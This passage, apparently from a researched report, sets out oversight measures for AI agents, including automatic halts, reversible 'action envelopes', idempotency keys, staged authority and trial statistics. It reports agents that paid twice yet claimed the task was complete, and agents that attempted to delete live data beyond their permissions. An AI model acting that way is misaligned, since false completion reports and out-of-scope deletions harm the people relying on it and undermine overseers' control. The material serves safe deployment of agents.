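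Halts do not prevent further falls. South Korea has a milder measure, the sidecar, which suspends only computer-generated orders. Kim's *Buy-side circuit breaker activated on Kosdaq after sharp surge on Thursday* (2026) reports one in February that lasted five minutes. On 28 July the exchange used sidecars early in the morning, but the main index still fell by more than 8% and triggered a 20-minute halt of all trading, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports another halt the next day. The halts may still have been useful, since they are meant to give people time to think, and the shares may really have been worth less.

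Two problems with trading halts also apply to agents. The threshold for a halt can be too high to help. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020) describes an earlier episode in which American trading did not halt. The consensus afterwards was that it should have, and the exchanges then narrowed the thresholds. A halt can also leave connected systems running. Optiver wants share and futures markets to coordinate more closely outside normal hours. Similarly, a company that halts an agent also has to halt any other agents that agent has started.

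A company can get better evidence about its own halts than exists for market halts. It can run the same faulty clean-up in a sandbox with and without the halt, and count the wrong deletions each time.

### Fast action only where people can undo it in time

In July 2026 Ghanem proposed that an accountable person define an "action envelope", a set of actions that a system may take at full speed without asking. The organisation must be able to undo each of these actions within a time it can tolerate, and people audit a sample of them afterwards. Any other action waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the system may not take it. Blocking a suspicious internet address belongs in the envelope if the block expires automatically. Disconnecting a live server belongs there only if the server can be restored automatically and someone has tested this.

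A mistake is undone in time only if people notice it before the chance to undo it ends and the restoration finishes before serious harm occurs. A 48-hour delay on deletions is too short if nobody checks during the 63 hours from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. PocketOS's data was restored after about three days, but its customers had needed it on the Saturday.

Ghanem's detailed rules are looser than this definition. Read literally, they allow an urgent action without approval if it is easy to undo or a reliable independent check exists, so an irreversible action could qualify. The definition is safer for an overconfident agent, because the check might miss the same error the agent missed. Ghanem also predicts that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample within such limits catches more errors than asking people to approve every action, but the paper is conceptual and includes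 no experiment to test this.

### Why undo often fails

*Can You Undo It?* lists three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or its user must already be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An email to an outsider fails the third requirement as soon as it arrives, even if it is unread. A payment fails the second, because the money is now in an account the sender does not control. The sender can ask for a refund, but a refund compensates for the payment without erasing it.

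Undoing an agent's change can also erase work that other people have done since. In the paper's tests, a colleague edited a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the backup removed both edits. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a decision about what to keep. Similarly, deleting a table that the agent had added to a database made the database look untouched, but also removed a row that someone else had since entered.

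Preparing for an undo in advance makes more actions reversible. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system in which every tool, before it acts, saves whatever an undo will need, such as a full copy of a database it is about to delete. Tools that send outside email or make payments have no undo, so the system delays those actions until other agents whose work could still force a change have finished.

It is also hard to tell which actions are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* sorts 536 tools into five classes. In its draft ratings, 203 of the tools change something, and 115 of those are in the least reversible class. When one author reviewed 148 ratings with AI assistance, he or she agreed with only 75 and rated 67 of the other tools as harder to undo. A company should therefore test an undo procedure on its own systems before relying on a reversibility rating.

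### How a retry can repeat a payment

Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection times out. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. A careful agent checks the account before trying again, but the original request may still be on its way. In that case, the agent finds no payment and sends another, and both go through.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated runs with faults of this kind, covering payments, posts, emails and other actions. When only the confirmation was lost, frontier models that had been told to act exactly once repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task.

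Until a delayed request arrives, an agent sees exactly the same evidence as it would if the request had been lost, so better judgement cannot solve this problem. If the agent always retries in time to finish the job, it will sometimes pay twice. Waiting reduces the risk, but removes it only if the agent waits longer than the longest possible delay. In a test with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, agents finished the job without duplicates in 34% of runs without an enforced wait, and in 84% with an enforced wait of up to an hour. The wait lengthened the average run from about 3 simulated minutes to about 50.

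The usual remedy is an idempotency key, the identifier mentioned earlier that lets a service discard duplicate requests. When Li made every simulated service accept these keys, the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the delayed-request tests, no retry with the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates in those tests came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. Software outside the model should therefore create one key per intended payment and reuse it for any retries.

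Keys can fail in other ways too. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) examines payment systems in which the service deletes a key before the sender's last retry. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a checkout protocol that requires a key in one version of its interface but leaves it optional in another.

### Matching authority to demonstrated ability

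*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al., February 2026) proposes that an agent's authority should depend on its record and its task. An agent with a weak record has a cap on the value of each transaction and works under mandatory oversight, while one with a strong record works with little intervention. A trusted agent can have standing permissions for routine work that people can easily undo. For high-stakes work, it receives access only when needed and only until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. The system cancels an agent's credentials if its record suddenly worsens or a monitor detects something suspicious.

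An agent can build a good record by taking only easy jobs, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single score with separate credentials for particular skills. Separate credentials are especially important for rare, damaging errors, because a thousand well-written emails provide almost no evidence about whether an agent can safely delete data. The framework is an untested proposal, and it doesn't specify how much authority a given number of successes should earn.

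Authority should also shrink as agents pass work on. Suppose a company's agent, A, hires a supplier's agent, B, to move a database, and B hires C to delete the old copies. B should give C access only to those copies, not everything B can reach. If C deletes live records anyway, A's claim is against B, because B remains responsible for the whole job. B can then seek compensation from C. In practice, the companies behind the agents would have to settle these claims.

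When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A usually cannot watch C directly, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A then has to judge how well B checks. In a long chain, this can leave nobody clearly responsible. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from the person who gave the original instruction. They also warn against adding a person who has no real control and serves only to take the blame.

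Liability gives B a reason to be careful but does not restore the records. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures between organisations are outside any one organisation's controls. A's owner can still keep one useful control by making its own database check every credential, including C's, so that the owner can cut off access without B's help.

### Widening authority in stages

A cautious company starts every type of action at the first stage and moves each type up separately. An agent might change settings on its own while it still needs approval for deletions.

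| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe only | Records what it would do while people do the work | Its choices were right when someone checked the outcome later |
| 2. Propose | Prepares each action for a person to approve | Its proposals were right, whether or not the person approved them, and reviewers catch planted errors |
| 3. Act on reversible matters | Acts alone where people can undo the effects in time | Few harmful attempts, successful restore tests and fast enough drills |
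| 4. Act more broadly | Also acts alone on other named types of action | Continued monitoring, and a new decision for each further type |

The observation stage is the safest place to collect many trials, but the agent's choices there have no effect. To see how the agent would handle the consequences of its own mistakes, the company also needs full runs in a sandbox. Approval rates are poor evidence at the second stage because tired reviewers approve almost everything.

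The company should write down the conditions for moving back before it widens anything. The agent returns to an earlier stage if:

- it takes a harmful irreversible action, or attempts one that a limit blocks
- the company changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its credentials
- its confidence no longer matches its results for that type of action
- a restore test fails, or a drill takes longer than the time available for undoing a mistake
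- it starts to receive more work, or different work, than the approval covered.

Anyone on duty should be able to move the agent back immediately, without proving that it was at fault. Moving it up should require a recorded decision by a named person, as Ghanem recommends for any change to the envelope.

In *HAIF*, Bara (2026) proposes similar levels for teams of people and AI systems, with measurable criteria for moving up or down, but has not yet tested them in the field. Bara also notes that oversight becomes harder to justify as the AI becomes more capable, even though the consequences of going without it grow.

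### What a clean trial can show

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 independent test actions and none is harmful. If its true rate of harmful actions is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent taking 10,000 actions a day would take about 30 harmful ones. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 test actions are too few to establish that.

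Whether 30 harmful actions a day is acceptable depends on the loss from each. In the earlier deletion example, a correct deletion gained 1, and a wrong one lost 10 with a backup or 1,000 without. Ten thousand deletions a day would gain about 10,000. Thirty wrong ones would lose 300 with backups but 30,000 without, so the same clean trial can justify autonomy when there are backups but not when there are none. Showing that the rate is no more than one harmful action a day would take about 30,000 clean trials, and showing no more than one a month would take about 900,000. Adding backups is usually much less work than running that many trials.

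The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If they are not, a common approximation, which Li also uses, divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of runs on the same task. If the 1,000 trials are 20 runs on each of 50 tasks and ρ is 0.3, they are equivalent to only about 1,000/6.7 ≈ 149 independent trials. The upper limit then rises to 2%, or 200 harmful actions a day. If none of the trials fail, they give no estimate of ρ, so the reviewer has to assume a value or estimate it from more common events, such as smaller mistakes.

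A model update weakens the evidence further, because the old model's record may not apply to the new one. If the new version has completed only 100 trials without an error, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3%, or 300 errors a day. Companies should keep the same model version where the provider allows it and repeat the trials after each change.

New tasks can matter even if they are rare. Suppose 2% of the agent's daily actions, or 200, are of a kind that the trial did not include. The trial results give no upper limit on errors in these actions. In the worst case all 200 are harmful, which brings the possible total to about 230 harmful actions a day.

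An agent can also have a clean record mainly because its limits prevented harm. If an agent tried to delete live data 12 times in 1,000 trials and its credential blocked every attempt, it caused no harm, but a broader credential would have let some or all of those deletions through. Anyone deciding whether to widen an agent's authority should therefore count attempts as well as completed harm, and wait long enough for hidden damage to appear.

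Finally, the team should fix the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials after each failure until the result looks good will underestimate the risk. One harmful action in 1,000 trials raises the upper limit to 0.47%, and bringing it back to 0.3% would take about 1,580 trials in total, with no further failures.

### Checklist for approval

A reviewer who cannot get the evidence in one of these rows should keep the agent at an earlier stage.

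| Subject | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| Scope | A written list of permitted actions, and the name of the person who approved it |
| Maximum loss | The worst result of one action under each credential the agent can reach, including any left in files |
| Credentials | Expiry dates, and a test in which the service rejected a forbidden action and a withdrawn credential |
| Separation | A failed attempt to reach the live system from the test system |
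| Undo | A recent restore test, its duration, and proof that the agent cannot delete the backup |
| Time to undo | A period for undoing mistakes that is longer than the slowest drill, including nights and weekends |
| Outside effects | A list of all messages, payments and disclosures, with one lasting idempotency key per payment |
| Caps and rate limits | Limits on total spending and on items changed, not just on single payments or commands |
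| Automatic halts | A drill that also stopped queued actions and any other agents involved |
| Confidence | Stated confidence compared with results, separately for each type of action |
| Trials | The number of separate tasks and runs, all harmful attempts, and the upper limit multiplied by the planned daily volume |
| Coverage | The share of planned work that resembles the trial, and the model version and tools it used |
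| Moving back | Written conditions, and the names of people who can apply them at any hour |
| Other organisations' agents | Who is liable for each part of the work, and how to cut off access without their help |
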